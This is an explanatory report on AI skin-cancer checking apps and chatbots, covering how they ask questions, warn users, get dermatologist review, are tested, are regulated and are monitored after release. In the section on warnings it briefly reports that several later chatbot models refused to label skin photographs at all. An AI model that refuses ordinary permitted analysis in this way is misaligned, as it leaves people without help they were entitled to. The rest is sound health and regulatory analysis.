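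Chatbots also need to ask questions, because users may not know which details matter. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) interviewed people as they discussed their own health questions with a chatbot. They found that people valued being asked for details even when this delayed the answer. In a randomised, blinded comparison with 130 participants, people preferred a version trained to ask questions over an ordinary one. These results show what people like, not whether they made safer decisions, but they give less reason to worry that a few questions about growth and bleeding will drive users away.

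### Declining to judge some lesions

For some lesions, the tool does best to abstain, giving no risk level and sending the user to a clinician. SkinVision's instructions advise against photographing spots under a nail, on the lips or genitals, or close in colour to the surrounding skin, and against using the app on skin types IV to VI. Skinive, a competing app, also excludes lesions under nails and on mucous membranes. These exclusions cover many of the acral and amelanotic melanomas that classifiers are least likely to recognise, though SkinVision's list does not include the palms or soles.

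An exclusion in a separate document protects only people who read it. SkinVision's users tap the location of the spot on a body map before the camera opens, so the software could stop anyone who selects a nail and tell them to see a doctor. It could do the same for the soles and palms until the developer has tested the classifier on those areas.

Referring every nail lesion would add few visits because few people photograph one. Pink and skin-coloured spots are harder to decide on because many harmless spots look that way. Amelanotic melanomas are so rare that the 10,000 example moles would include between one and four. If one photographed spot in ten had little pigment, referring them all would mean about 1,000 visits. That is a lot of visits for so few melanomas, although they would also find some basal cell carcinomas. The tool could narrow the group by asking whether the spot is growing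 or has failed to heal, or it could pass the photograph to a dermatologist.

SkinVision already sells a similar service. Its help page on using the app describes a "Standard Check", in which specialists assess the photograph within about 48 hours, and SkinVision recommends it for spots that do not stand out from the skin. The instructions advise people with dark skin against using the automated check, and because subscriptions do not cover the Standard Check, they may have to pay extra for an assessment.

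### Reminders and help with booking

A timed reminder to rescan a mole gives the app another chance to detect a melanoma it missed. ICGP (2019), the professional body for Irish GPs, recommended SkinVision's app partly because its reminders would pick up changing moles. However, according to the current instructions, the algorithm does not analyse changes between photographs, and users cannot overlay one picture on another. The algorithm assesses each new picture separately and may well miss the same melanoma again.

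Three months is also a long time for a fast-growing tumour. At the illustrative growth rate used earlier, a nodular melanoma would thicken from 0.5 mm to 2 mm in that time. A four-week reminder for new or raised spots and a longer interval for flat, familiar ones would better match how melanomas grow.

The reminder should ask whether the spot has changed, show the old photograph for comparison, and send anyone who answers yes to a doctor instead of back to the classifier. This also limits false alarms from repeated scanning. Scanning one harmless mole four times a year with the example tool would give up to a 63 percent chance of at least one false alarm that year (1 − 0.78⁴).

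Help with booking is meant to address a different problem, that of flagged users who never go to an appointment. Skin Analytics, the company behind DERM, describes a service it runs in *How do I receive my results*. If the company recommends a face-to-face appointment, it informs the patient's insurer, who contacts the patient to arrange it. A nurse or GP may also call to make sure the patient understands the result.

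Sixteen of the example tool's flagged melanomas were in people who would not have seen a doctor unprompted. If booking help raised their attendance from 66 percent, the lower of the French rates, to 90 percent, about four more of them would get an earlier diagnosis (16 × 0.24). If the help worked equally well for everyone flagged, each additional early diagnosis would come with roughly 55 visits for harmless moles. That is well within the 200-to-1 ratio, so once a developer has accepted the tool's false alarms, helping flagged people to attend is one of the better uses of money.

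SkinVision users can download each photograph with its rating as a PDF, which lets a doctor at the appointment compare the mole with its earlier appearance. But a GP in the Dutch pilot changed a planned referral after seeing a low-risk rating, so it might be better for reports to doctors to put the dated photographs first and the rating last.

### Information without a verdict

Google's randomised study, led by Rory Sayres and published in *JAMA Dermatology* in April 2026, tested whether a list of possible conditions helps people decide for themselves. The 2,345 US participants had all looked for information about a skin concern in the previous year, and they evaluated 11,725 cases, an average of five each (Practical Dermatology, *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study*, 2026). The photographs came from 127 patients of a teledermatology service, and participants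 imagined the problem was their own (Lutton, *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses*, 2026).

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first could use web searches and other familiar tools. The second used a prototype that showed three to seven conditions matched by AI, with textbook pictures and details of symptoms and treatment. The third saw the same screens, but with conditions supplied by a panel of dermatologists. This group's results showed how much a perfectly accurate AI could help.

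| Share of case evaluations | Web search | AI's list | Dermatologists' list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant named a condition | 41% | 62% | 62% |
| The name matched the dermatologists' diagnosis | 8% | 23% | 36% |
| The name did not match | 33% | 39% | 26% |
| Participant chose the right next step | 60% | No significant improvement | 63% |

The row for names that did not match follows from the two above it. The AI's list nearly tripled the share of participants who gave a correct name, but it also raised the share who gave a wrong one, because many more people gave a name. Participants with the list were also more confident in their answers. For someone with a melanoma, being confident in the wrong name may be worse than not knowing.

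Using the AI's list hardly improved participants' choice of next step, such as a home remedy or an urgent appointment. Those who used it chose a less urgent step than dermatologists would in 30 percent of cases, against 27 percent for the web search group. If the same shift applied to 50 people with melanomas, one or two more would underestimate the urgency. But the cases covered skin conditions of all kinds, so these figures don't show whether the extra mistakes involved cancers or rashes.

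Even with the dermatologists' list, more than a third of users' next steps were wrong, so better AI alone would not fix this kind of tool. Sayres and Liu suggest the information was too general, because it described each condition by name without reflecting how severe the case was. They had deliberately avoided telling users what to do.

People may behave differently when the skin problem is their own. *Navigating Skin Concerns with AI* (Sayres, Devon-Sand and colleagues, 2025) describes 110 people in a Californian community who used an app about their own skin concerns and then spoke to a clinician. Many relied on Medi-Cal, the state's health insurance for people on low incomes, and the app was available in four languages. The share who could correctly name their condition rose by 260 percent but stayed low. Clinicians found that the app's suggestions broadly matched their own assessment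 86 percent of the time.

Participants relied heavily on matching their skin to the example pictures. That is risky for melanoma, because an early or pink one may look more like the picture of a mole or a pimple than the textbook melanoma. *Bridging the Gap Between Community, Academia, and Industry* (Devon-Sand, Siegel and colleagues) reports on 75 people from what appears to be the same project. After using the app, 46 percent felt able to name their condition, up from 31 percent, but participants' level of concern and planned next steps did not change significantly. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a modest change in either direction.

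Both projects point to a simple design change, which is to base the advice on the whole list. If any condition on it is a skin cancer, the advice above the list should be to see a doctor, whatever the most likely match. This would cause more false alarms, since a cautious list will often include a cancer. myGP's *Check your skin concerns with an AI powered skin scanner* describes a British app that lists five likely conditions and advises whether to see a doctor. Its publicity addresses people with concerns they do not want to take to a GP yet, under the slogan "Skip the queue!". These users could benefit most from a prompt to see a doctor, but the slogan presents the app as a way to avoid seeing one.

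### Warnings

Warnings are the easiest safeguard to add, but chatbot makers have been dropping some of them. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) gave chatbot models 500 skin photographs, half of them of malignant lesions, along with mammograms, chest X-rays and written medical questions. They submitted each item three times and counted the answers that said the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice. The share of image answers with such a warning fell from 19.6 percent for 2023 models to 1.05 percent for 2025 models.

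Disclaimers on skin results became rarer at every company, but the size of the drop varied widely. The rate fell from 11.8 percent to zero for OpenAI's models and from 3.3 percent to zero for xAI's, while Google's Gemini fell only from 33.8 percent in 2024 to 26 percent in 2025. The 1.05 percent average cannot include Gemini, because the four models from 2025 average about 7 percent on skin photographs.

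Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so the study does not show that chatbots stopped giving it. For someone with a mole, that advice matters more than a statement about the software's qualifications. Companies have also replaced the models since the tests in early 2025, and several later models refused to label skin photographs at all.

More worryingly, models attached disclaimers more often to high-risk images than to low-risk ones. If a model misclassifies a melanoma as a mole, it may treat the image as low risk, and the user would then be less likely to get a warning when they most need one.

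Sharma and colleagues did not test whether users read or heed disclaimers, and there is reason to doubt that warnings do much. A warning that appears with every result doesn't help users tell a wrong "low risk" result from a correct one. Skinive warns of errors caused by skin type, camera quality and lighting, so a user with pale skin, a new phone and good light may think the warning doesn't apply to them. Even after a doctor referred them, a quarter or more of the French patients did not see a dermatologist.

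Warnings are still worth including because they take little effort to add, but a developer who relies on them for safety should show that they work. A simple test would be to ask users, a week after a "low risk" result, what they would do if the spot began to grow. If most say they would scan it again, the warning has failed.

### Having dermatologists check the photographs

In the Dutch cohort, a panel of teledermatologists reviewed every photograph. The app gave its rating immediately, and if the panel disagreed, the user received a correction within 48 hours. The panel raised 1,277 of the 45,990 low-risk ratings to high risk (2.8 percent) and lowered 5,098 of the 15,083 high-risk ratings (33.8 percent). Together, these changes cut the number of high-risk ratings by a quarter. Nobody checked the corrections against histopathology, so it is unknown how often the panel was right.

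Reviewers had to look at three high-risk photographs for each rating they lowered, but 36 low-risk photographs for each rating they raised. A company with a limited budget will therefore be tempted to review only the high-risk results.

SkinVision now appears to do roughly that. According to its page for healthcare professionals, dermatologists review high-risk cases and those marked "in review", for which SkinVision promises a recommendation in around 48 hours (*What does In Review mean*). SkinVision does not list ordinary low-risk results among the cases they check. The arrangement dates back to at least 2019, when ICGP wrote that dermatologists triaged the high-risk moles and would assess the others for a modest fee. The page for healthcare professionals also cites the Dutch cohort as evidence for the app, but in that study dermatologists had looked at the low-risk photographs too.

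Reviewing only the flagged photographs reduces false alarms, but it cannot correct false reassurance. It can even add to it, when a dermatologist wrongly lowers the rating of a real melanoma. The next table applies the cohort's correction rates to the 10,000 example moles. It assumes that reviewers wrongly lower two of the 40 flagged melanomas and recognise five of the ten that the tool cleared:

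| Photographs that dermatologists review | Number reviewed | Melanomas missed | False alarms | Total harm if one missed melanoma equals 200 needless visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 2,189 | 4,189 |
| "High risk" only | 2,229 | 12 | 1,438 | 3,838 |
| "Low risk" only | 7,771 | 5 | 2,402 | 3,402 |
| All | 10,000 | 7 | 1,651 | 3,051 |

On these assumptions, full review does the least harm, and skipping the low-risk photographs misses five more melanomas. This result depends on how well dermatologists can judge phone photographs. The London trial's dermatologists caught nearly all the cancers from photographs, but staff had taken those through a magnifying lens. If reviewers recognised only one of the ten cleared melanomas, reviewing the low-risk photographs would add a lot of work and leave total harm almost unchanged.

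Staff time is the main obstacle. Also reviewing the 7,771 low-risk photographs reduces harm by the equivalent of 787 needless visits, so it is worthwhile only if each review takes less than about a tenth of the resources of a visit. Reviewing every photograph would be worthwhile at one minute each, but not at the 10 minutes per remote review that Marsden and colleagues assumed, when the burden would far outweigh the benefit. Otherwise, a company could review only the riskier low-risk photographs, such as those with scores just below the threshold, those of lesions with little pigment, and those from users who have already had a melanoma.

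Some users might pay more to have a dermatologist check the AI's result. European Medical Journal's *AI Skin Cancer Detection Apps Gain Value with Dermatologist Input* describes a Dutch survey in which 1,953 of 11,621 people invited stated the most they would pay for a skin cancer check. The median was €5 for AI alone, €20 for AI with a teledermatologist and €50 for a visit in person. In another survey, summarised in *Patient Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Telemedicine in Dermatology*, 524 of 603 people strongly preferred a dermatologist's diagnosis of a suspected skin cancer, and 73 would accept one from AI alone.

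Participants in the Rotterdam experiment trusted a result more when a dermatologist had checked it, so an app that advertises its panel of dermatologists may lead users to place more trust in results that none of them has seen. The app should show with each result whether a person has looked at that photograph. If a review is still under way, the app should withhold the rating until it is finished, because someone who reads "low risk" may never open a later correction.

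## Testing, approving and monitoring a product

The safeguards described so far help only if they work for people at home, so a developer has to test the whole product there, not just the classifier. Such a test is large and slow, and regulators do not always ask for one.

### What a home test should include

A product should be tested with the people it is meant for. For an app on general sale, that means lay adults of all ages and skin types who choose their own moles and photograph them on their own phones, without help from staff. The FDA already applies this idea to devices for dermatologists. Its March 2026 order in the Federal Register, *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices*, requires representative users to select the lesions for clinical tests, so that a device is tested on the lesions its users would pick.

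Researchers should count every attempt, including failed photographs. For each melanoma that someone tries to photograph, researchers should record whether that person was ultimately advised to see a doctor. A rejected photograph with no referral then counts as a miss, as it would in real life. Researchers should also report results for melanoma separately.

The hardest part of testing is following up the lesions rated "low risk". Researchers can't justify removing thousands of harmless moles to prove that they are harmless, so a dermatologist can examine each participant soon after the photograph, and the researchers can search pathology records over the next two years.

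Developers testing a mole-checking app cannot rely on users to report what happened afterwards. Oregon Health & Science University released an iPhone app called MoleMapper in 2015, hoping that users' photographs would help train a melanoma classifier. According to The Hospitalist, many users did not want researchers to use their pictures, or never sent in their biopsy results. By 2021 the team had concluded that it could not even build an app that sorted patients by urgency. A test should therefore ask users at the start for permission to obtain their pathology reports directly.

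One study cannot measure both a product's accuracy and its effect on behaviour. If every participant soon sees a dermatologist, a wrong result harms nobody, but the study can't show whether it would have kept people from seeing a doctor. A second study must give access to a random group, let them act on the results, and compare how soon doctors diagnose melanomas in people with and without access, and how thick the tumours are.

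### How many melanomas a test needs

If a tool misses a share m of melanomas, the chance that it catches all n melanomas in a test is (1 − m)ⁿ. A tool that misses 14 percent would still catch all 20 melanomas in a test about 5 percent of the time (0.86²⁰). The perfect scores of two apps on 20 melanomas in the December 2026 test therefore rule out only miss rates above about 14 percent, which means sensitivities below about 86 percent. The earlier limit for those apps, a sensitivity of 83 percent, was slightly lower because it came from a two-sided interval, which also allows for error in the other direction.

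Showing that a tool misses fewer than 5 percent takes 59 melanomas without a single miss (0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048). Each miss raises the number:

| Misses in the test | Melanomas needed to show a miss rate under 10% | Melanomas needed to show a miss rate under 5% | Moles to photograph for the 5% test, if 1 in 200 is melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 11,800 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 18,600 |
| 3 | 76 | 153 | 30,600 |
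| 6 | 116 | 234 | 46,800 |

The smallest test would also fail many good products. A tool with a true miss rate of only 2 percent would have just a 30 percent chance of catching all 59 melanomas. With 234 melanomas and up to six misses allowed, it would pass about four times in five. A company that trusts its product therefore has a reason to pay for the larger study.

These numbers are hard to reach. Even the SPOT trial, with about 19,000 participants, recorded only 55 melanomas in its first year. Researchers can collect melanomas faster by recruiting people whom a GP has already referred and asking them to photograph the lesion at home before the hospital appointment. If 3 percent of the lesions are melanomas, as among the urgent referrals in Birmingham, about 2,000 lesions would include 59 melanomas. But a GP would already have been concerned about each of them, so the result would probably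 overstate how well the tool detects melanomas that look harmless. Such a study can serve as a first test to pass before the larger study of ordinary users.

The same calculation applies to every group that needs its own figure. Few developers will find 59 melanomas in people with the darkest skin before release. Partly for this reason, the FDA's order requires monitoring of dermatologists' devices after release, to gather data on groups in which skin cancer is rare.

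### What a European certificate means

A medical device needs a CE mark to be sold in the European Union, and the checks required depend on its risk class. For ordinary Class I devices, the manufacturer itself declares that the product meets the rules. From Class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body must examine the company's evidence, with the strictest examination for Class III, which includes pacemakers.

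Mole-checking apps could once go on sale as Class I devices, which manufacturers certify themselves. The SPOT trial's entry in Onderzoek met Mensen lists SkinVision's app, which a large insurer was offering to its customers, in that class. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in 2021, puts software that informs a diagnosis in Class IIa or higher, and in Class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. Some older Class I software can stay on sale until the end of 2028 while its maker completes the new process. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes that would move some software back into lower classes, so a buyer should check which rules applied when a product was certified.

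SkinVision's app is now in Class IIa, while DERM, the British system, is in Class III. Both can tell someone that a lesion needs no doctor, and a wrong answer from either could be fatal. The classes probably differ because the companies describe their products' purposes differently. SkinVision (2026) describes an "informational indication" that a spot may need checking, while Skin Analytics describes an autonomous clinical decision.

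A product's regulatory class shows how much scrutiny it received for its stated purpose, but doesn't measure its accuracy. A certificate for use in clinics provides little information about use at home.

### The United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, was the first US agency to act against mole-checking apps. Health Discovery Corporation began selling MelApp in 2011 for $1.99. Users photographed a mole and entered other information, and the app rated the melanoma risk as low, medium or high. In February 2015 the FTC charged that the company had deceptively claimed that the app's accuracy was scientifically proven. Under the settlement, the company may claim that a device detects melanoma only if it has reliable evidence from human clinical testing of that device. The company also had to give up $17,963.

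The FTC's second case was over Mole Detective, the app that told low-risk users they needed no consultation and sold for up to $4.99. Some defendants settled at once, and the commission voted 4 to 1 to take the others to court. The last of them, Avrom Lasarow, later agreed to stop making deceptive health claims. The FTC's consumer protection director said the agency had found no scientific evidence that the app could accurately assess melanoma risk.

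Both cases concerned the sellers' claims and set no minimum accuracy. An app with modest advertising could miss just as many melanomas without breaking the same rule. The FTC also acted only after the apps had been on sale, in MelApp's case for about four years.

The FDA is supposed to examine a device before anyone sells it. By its March 2026 order, it had not cleared, approved or otherwise authorised any phone or web app that gives laypeople diagnostic information about skin lesions, but researchers could still download ten mole-checking apps the following month.

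The order made approval easier for devices that help dermatologists, moving them from the FDA's strictest class to the middle one. Most members of the FDA's advisory panel had thought the evidence too weak for this change, so the agency added conditions. A device must catch at least 90 percent of the cancers most likely to spread, or its maker must justify a lower figure on clinical grounds. Doctors must be more accurate with the device than without it. The maker must also monitor real-world use unless the FDA decides the earlier data are sufficient. A home app has no dermatologist to correct it, so it should have to meet at least these conditions.

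In draft guidance from April 2023, which The Hospitalist described, the FDA gave the example of a company that wanted to offer patients a home version of its skin tool for clinicians. The company would have to submit a new application, because the change could expose patients to "many new, unconsidered risks".

A company cannot easily avoid US device rules by calling its app decision support. The law exempts some decision-support software, but Squire Patton Boggs' *FDA Continues to Ease Regulatory Hurdles for Wearable Health Products*, a law firm's summary of guidance that the FDA updated in January 2026, notes that the exemption does not cover software intended to analyse medical images. General chatbots are harder to classify because US rules depend heavily on what the maker intends a product to do, and their makers do not sell them as mole checkers, although people use them that way.

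SkinVision is trying to become the first such app to get through FDA review. In March 2026 it announced a collaboration with the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, on the pivotal trial that the FDA requires. The trial will assess how the app performs on US users, but the announcement gave no sample size, target sensitivity or end date. Because the Mayo Clinic has a financial interest in the technology, it is more important that the researchers publish their protocol before they see results and that pathologists who do not know the app's ratings make the diagnoses.

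### DERM Zero

The most ambitious certified product so far is DERM Zero, which Skin Analytics (2026) unveiled on 16 June 2026. It has a Class III mark, works from ordinary phone photographs and clears lesions without a clinician's review. The company offers it through health providers, such as GP practices and pharmacies, not directly to the public. According to Skin Analytics' *Introducing DERM Zero*, the user takes one picture showing where the lesion is and one close-up, and the software either discharges the person or refers them to the provider's specialist service.

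The company's instructions for clinicians, dated January 2026, give figures for each kind of image. The last column shows the margin over guessing:

| Images | Melanomas caught | Harmless lesions cleared | Margin over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermoscopic image only | 96.0% | 77.5% | 74 points |
| Phone photographs only | 97.1% | 51.1% | 48 points |
| Both together | 96.5% | 78.1% | 75 points |

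Without the lens, the software keeps its sensitivity by flagging about half of all harmless lesions. That is a sensible choice for a product used without a clinician, but among the 10,000 example moles DERM Zero would raise about 4,900 false alarms and miss one or two melanomas. If one missed melanoma is as bad as 200 needless visits, the total harm equals about 5,200 needless visits, compared with 4,189 for the example tool. In the higher-risk group, DERM Zero would do less than half the harm of the example tool (about 6,500 against 14,100). It therefore looks better suited to people with a suspicious lesion than to everyone with a phone. Skin Analytics tells clinicians to rely on phone photographs alone only when the patient has no access to dermoscopy or the lesion is too large for the lens.

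The sensitivity figure has a 95 percent confidence interval of 95.3 to 98.2 percent, which implies roughly 500 melanomas, far more than any test of a consumer app has included. Outsiders cannot check the data, though. The company describes them as a large, consecutive set from real-world use and gives the source as "data held on file". Every clinical study that the instructions describe by name, including the London trial, used dermoscopic images.

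The company's monitoring does not fill this gap either. Skin Analytics' *Over 230,000 patients assessed across the UK* reports that DERM caught 97 percent of 1,889 melanomas between December 2023 and November 2025. That is strong evidence for the hospital service, although DERM still missed about 57 melanomas. The period ended before DERM Zero launched, and the patients came from National Health Service (NHS) cancer services, where staff normally use the lens. The DERM Zero page nevertheless lists a 97 percent cancer detection rate among its evidence.

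The product's purpose has also changed quickly. The January instructions, for version 5.0, allow patients to take photographs but not to use the results. Skin Analytics' *Instructions For Use (For Patients)* (2026), issued in May for version 5.1, allows patients to use the software to decide whether to see a health professional. The studies in the January instructions measured how well the software reads images, not what patients do when they read a result at home.

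Some of the patient instructions are better than those of consumer apps. They tell people not to keep submitting the same lesion in the hope of a different answer, and they exclude the palms, soles and nails, where classifiers may miss acral melanoma. The sample "no further action" message lists changes that should prompt a visit, but it gives no time limit or miss rate. The software does not use symptoms or medical history. The launch announcement promised "dermatologist-level reassurance". The instructions also describe DERM as at least as good as a dermatologist at identifying skin cancers, but they warn that it could still miss one.

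Failed photographs are another weak point. In 2025, DERM could not assess 1.8 percent of 117,824 lesions in clinical use, and those patients went to a clinician automatically. A patient at home whose photograph is too dark is told to try again or to see a professional "if you are concerned". Elsewhere, the instructions advise anyone who repeatedly fails to get a result to seek medical advice. A provider could do better by receiving the failed attempt and contacting the patient.

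Skin Analytics' *Approved Hardware List* (2026) approves 20 iPhones and 14 Samsung Galaxy phones for taking DERM Zero photographs without a lens. It excludes the iPhone 12 and all phones from other manufacturers. The restriction limits access but is good practice for software whose answers can change with the camera. The app should block unapproved phones, because few patients will look up the list.

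Providers should also decide who gets a human check. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* allows the NHS to use DERM only while the company collects further evidence, and on the condition that a health professional reviews the results of people with black or brown skin during that time. The patient instructions for DERM advise caution on the darkest skin types, on which the company has tested it less. A provider that offers DERM Zero could go further and adopt the review that NICE recommends.

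### Apps on sale, and how quickly they change

Most apps have much less evidence than DERM. A task force of the European Academy of Dermatology and Venereology (EADV), a professional body for skin doctors, searched app stores across 44 European countries and found 38 AI skin cancer apps in May 2026. According to Dermatology Times' *EADV Review Reveals Gaps in Safety, Privacy, and Validation for Dermatology Apps* (2026), only one of the 17 apps that were new since the task force's earlier search had any peer-reviewed evidence.

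| What the 38 apps disclosed | Share of apps |
|---|---|
| Cost | 92% |
| Data privacy | 87% |
| Extent of clinical validation | 32% |
| Varied skin tones in the training data | 21% |
| Similar performance across patient groups and phones | 13% |
| Monitoring after release | 8% |

The 8 percent figure represents three of 38 apps. The task force relied mostly on store listings and websites, and Dermatology Times' *EADV Review Finds Major Safety and Transparency Gaps* (2026) notes that most developers did not answer the task force's requests for documents. Some may have run tests they never mentioned, but a buyer cannot base a purchase on an unpublished test. The review's most quoted figure, that 2 percent of apps reported a CE mark, covers all 420 dermatology apps it found, including calculators and disease guides that may not need one.

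Australian app stores offered 34 consumer apps for skin cancer prevention, detection or mole tracking between April and July 2025. Of the 17 that used AI, four reported European or Australian approval. Three of the apps disappeared from the stores during those months. Another, Scanoma, had dropped its AI analysis in 2024 and was sending photographs to dermatologists instead.

Of the 66 such apps on sale in 2019, 14 were still available in 2025, as were 5 of the 43 from 2017 and 2 of the 39 from 2014. Some withdrawals were a good thing, since regulators and dermatologists acted to have several apps removed. But the turnover also makes evidence go out of date. Almost half of the apps on sale in 2017 had gone by 2019, whereas the FDA expects a monitoring study of a dermatologists' device to finish enrolling patients within about three years.

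Star ratings are no substitute for testing and monitoring. The mole-checking apps in Australia's Apple store averaged 4.2 out of 5. Someone whose melanoma an app wrongly labelled harmless may be pleased with the result, and will probably have rated the app long before learning of the error.

A developer can retrain an app's classifier or move its threshold while the app is on sale, and users may not notice. The FDA says that changing the threshold or training data of a device used by dermatologists would probably require a new clearance, unless the agency had already approved a plan for the change. A buyer can get similar protection through a contract that requires the supplier to announce each change and repeat the accuracy test on a fixed set of photographs.

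### Finding missed melanomas after release

Even a large test before release will include few melanomas from each group of users, so a developer should keep counting them after release. This is difficult mainly because the developer never hears about most of the product's mistakes.

The SPOT trial's planned link to Palga, the Dutch national pathology database, offers a way round this. The researchers intend to keep searching the database for two years after each group's year with the app.

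Photographs checked by an app need careful matching to later pathology reports. A report may give only the site of the tumour, such as the left calf, and a person can have several moles there. A melanoma that appears 20 months after a photograph may be new, and counting it as a miss would make the app look worse than it is. A slow-growing melanoma that nobody has removed after two years would go uncounted, making the app look better than it is. Researchers can reduce these errors by recording the exact spot on a body map, storing the photograph, and reporting misses at 6, 12 and 24 months. They should also publish how thick the missed tumours were and how long each person waited, to show how serious the misses were.

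Insurers and national health services are best placed to link app checks to pathology records, because they can ask for consent when they offer the app and already know who the users are. SkinVision says its app has done more than six million checks for over three million people. If one in ten of those users had agreed to a link with their pathology records, the company could have measured its miss rate on more melanomas than any trial has. Chatbot makers cannot make this link because they do not know which conversations were about a melanoma. Many countries lack a national pathology database, so providers there would have to contact users directly.

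A product should stop clearing moles if it misses more melanomas than the agreed limit, if its misses cluster on one phone model or skin type, or if the share of lesions it rates low risk changes suddenly. It should not resume until someone has explained the finding. This last change can be detected without pathology data and can reveal a faulty update within days.

### Stricter rules and the loss of access

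Dermatologists who want stricter rules argue that a company should prove its app safe before selling it. Roxana Daneshjou, who helped test chatbots' warnings, told The Hospitalist that consumer diagnosis made her nervous and that developers need good studies of consumers, with follow-up, before release.

The argument against a demanding test is that it may leave no products on the market. Justin Ko, a dermatologist at Stanford, warned in the same article of "holding too high of a bar" and pointed out that doing nothing also causes harm, because shortages of specialists keep people from getting treatable conditions checked. Most small companies could not run a study of 46,800 moles. People who cannot find an approved app may also turn to a chatbot, which no regulator has examined for this purpose.

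How much useful access a rule removes depends on how well the removed tools work. In the earlier example, a tool that catches half of all melanomas delays as many diagnoses as it speeds up, so taking it off sale would cause no net delay and would spare users its false alarms. Several of the apps tested in 2026 caught about half of melanomas or fewer. Removing a tool that catches 90 percent would harm people who would otherwise ignore a melanoma, but such a tool should be able to pass a fair test. Enforcing existing rules could close much of the gap, since many apps on sale show no sign of having met them.

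NICE's approach to DERM suggests a compromise for promising products. A regulator or insurer could allow limited use through health providers after a moderate test, such as one that included 59 melanomas and missed no more than one or two. That result would at least make a miss rate above about 10 percent unlikely. The regulator or insurer would require linked follow-up and withdraw permission if the company stopped reporting. Until the larger study is complete, the tool could prompt people to see a doctor but could not tell anyone that a mole was harmless. Users would get most of the earlier diagnoses while evidence on false reassurance was still being collected.

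### Questions to ask about any product

- Which version did the researchers test, and is it the version on sale now?
- Did ordinary people choose the moles and photograph them on their own phones?
- How many melanomas were in the test, and how many did the tool miss? Fewer than 59 cannot show a miss rate under 5 percent.
- How many photographs did the tool reject, and what did it tell those users to do?
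- Who checked the lesions rated "low risk", and for how long?
- How many of the melanomas were on dark skin, or on palms, soles and nails?
- Does the certificate cover people checking themselves, or only use by clinicians?
- How does the company find the melanomas it has missed since release, and where does it publish the number?
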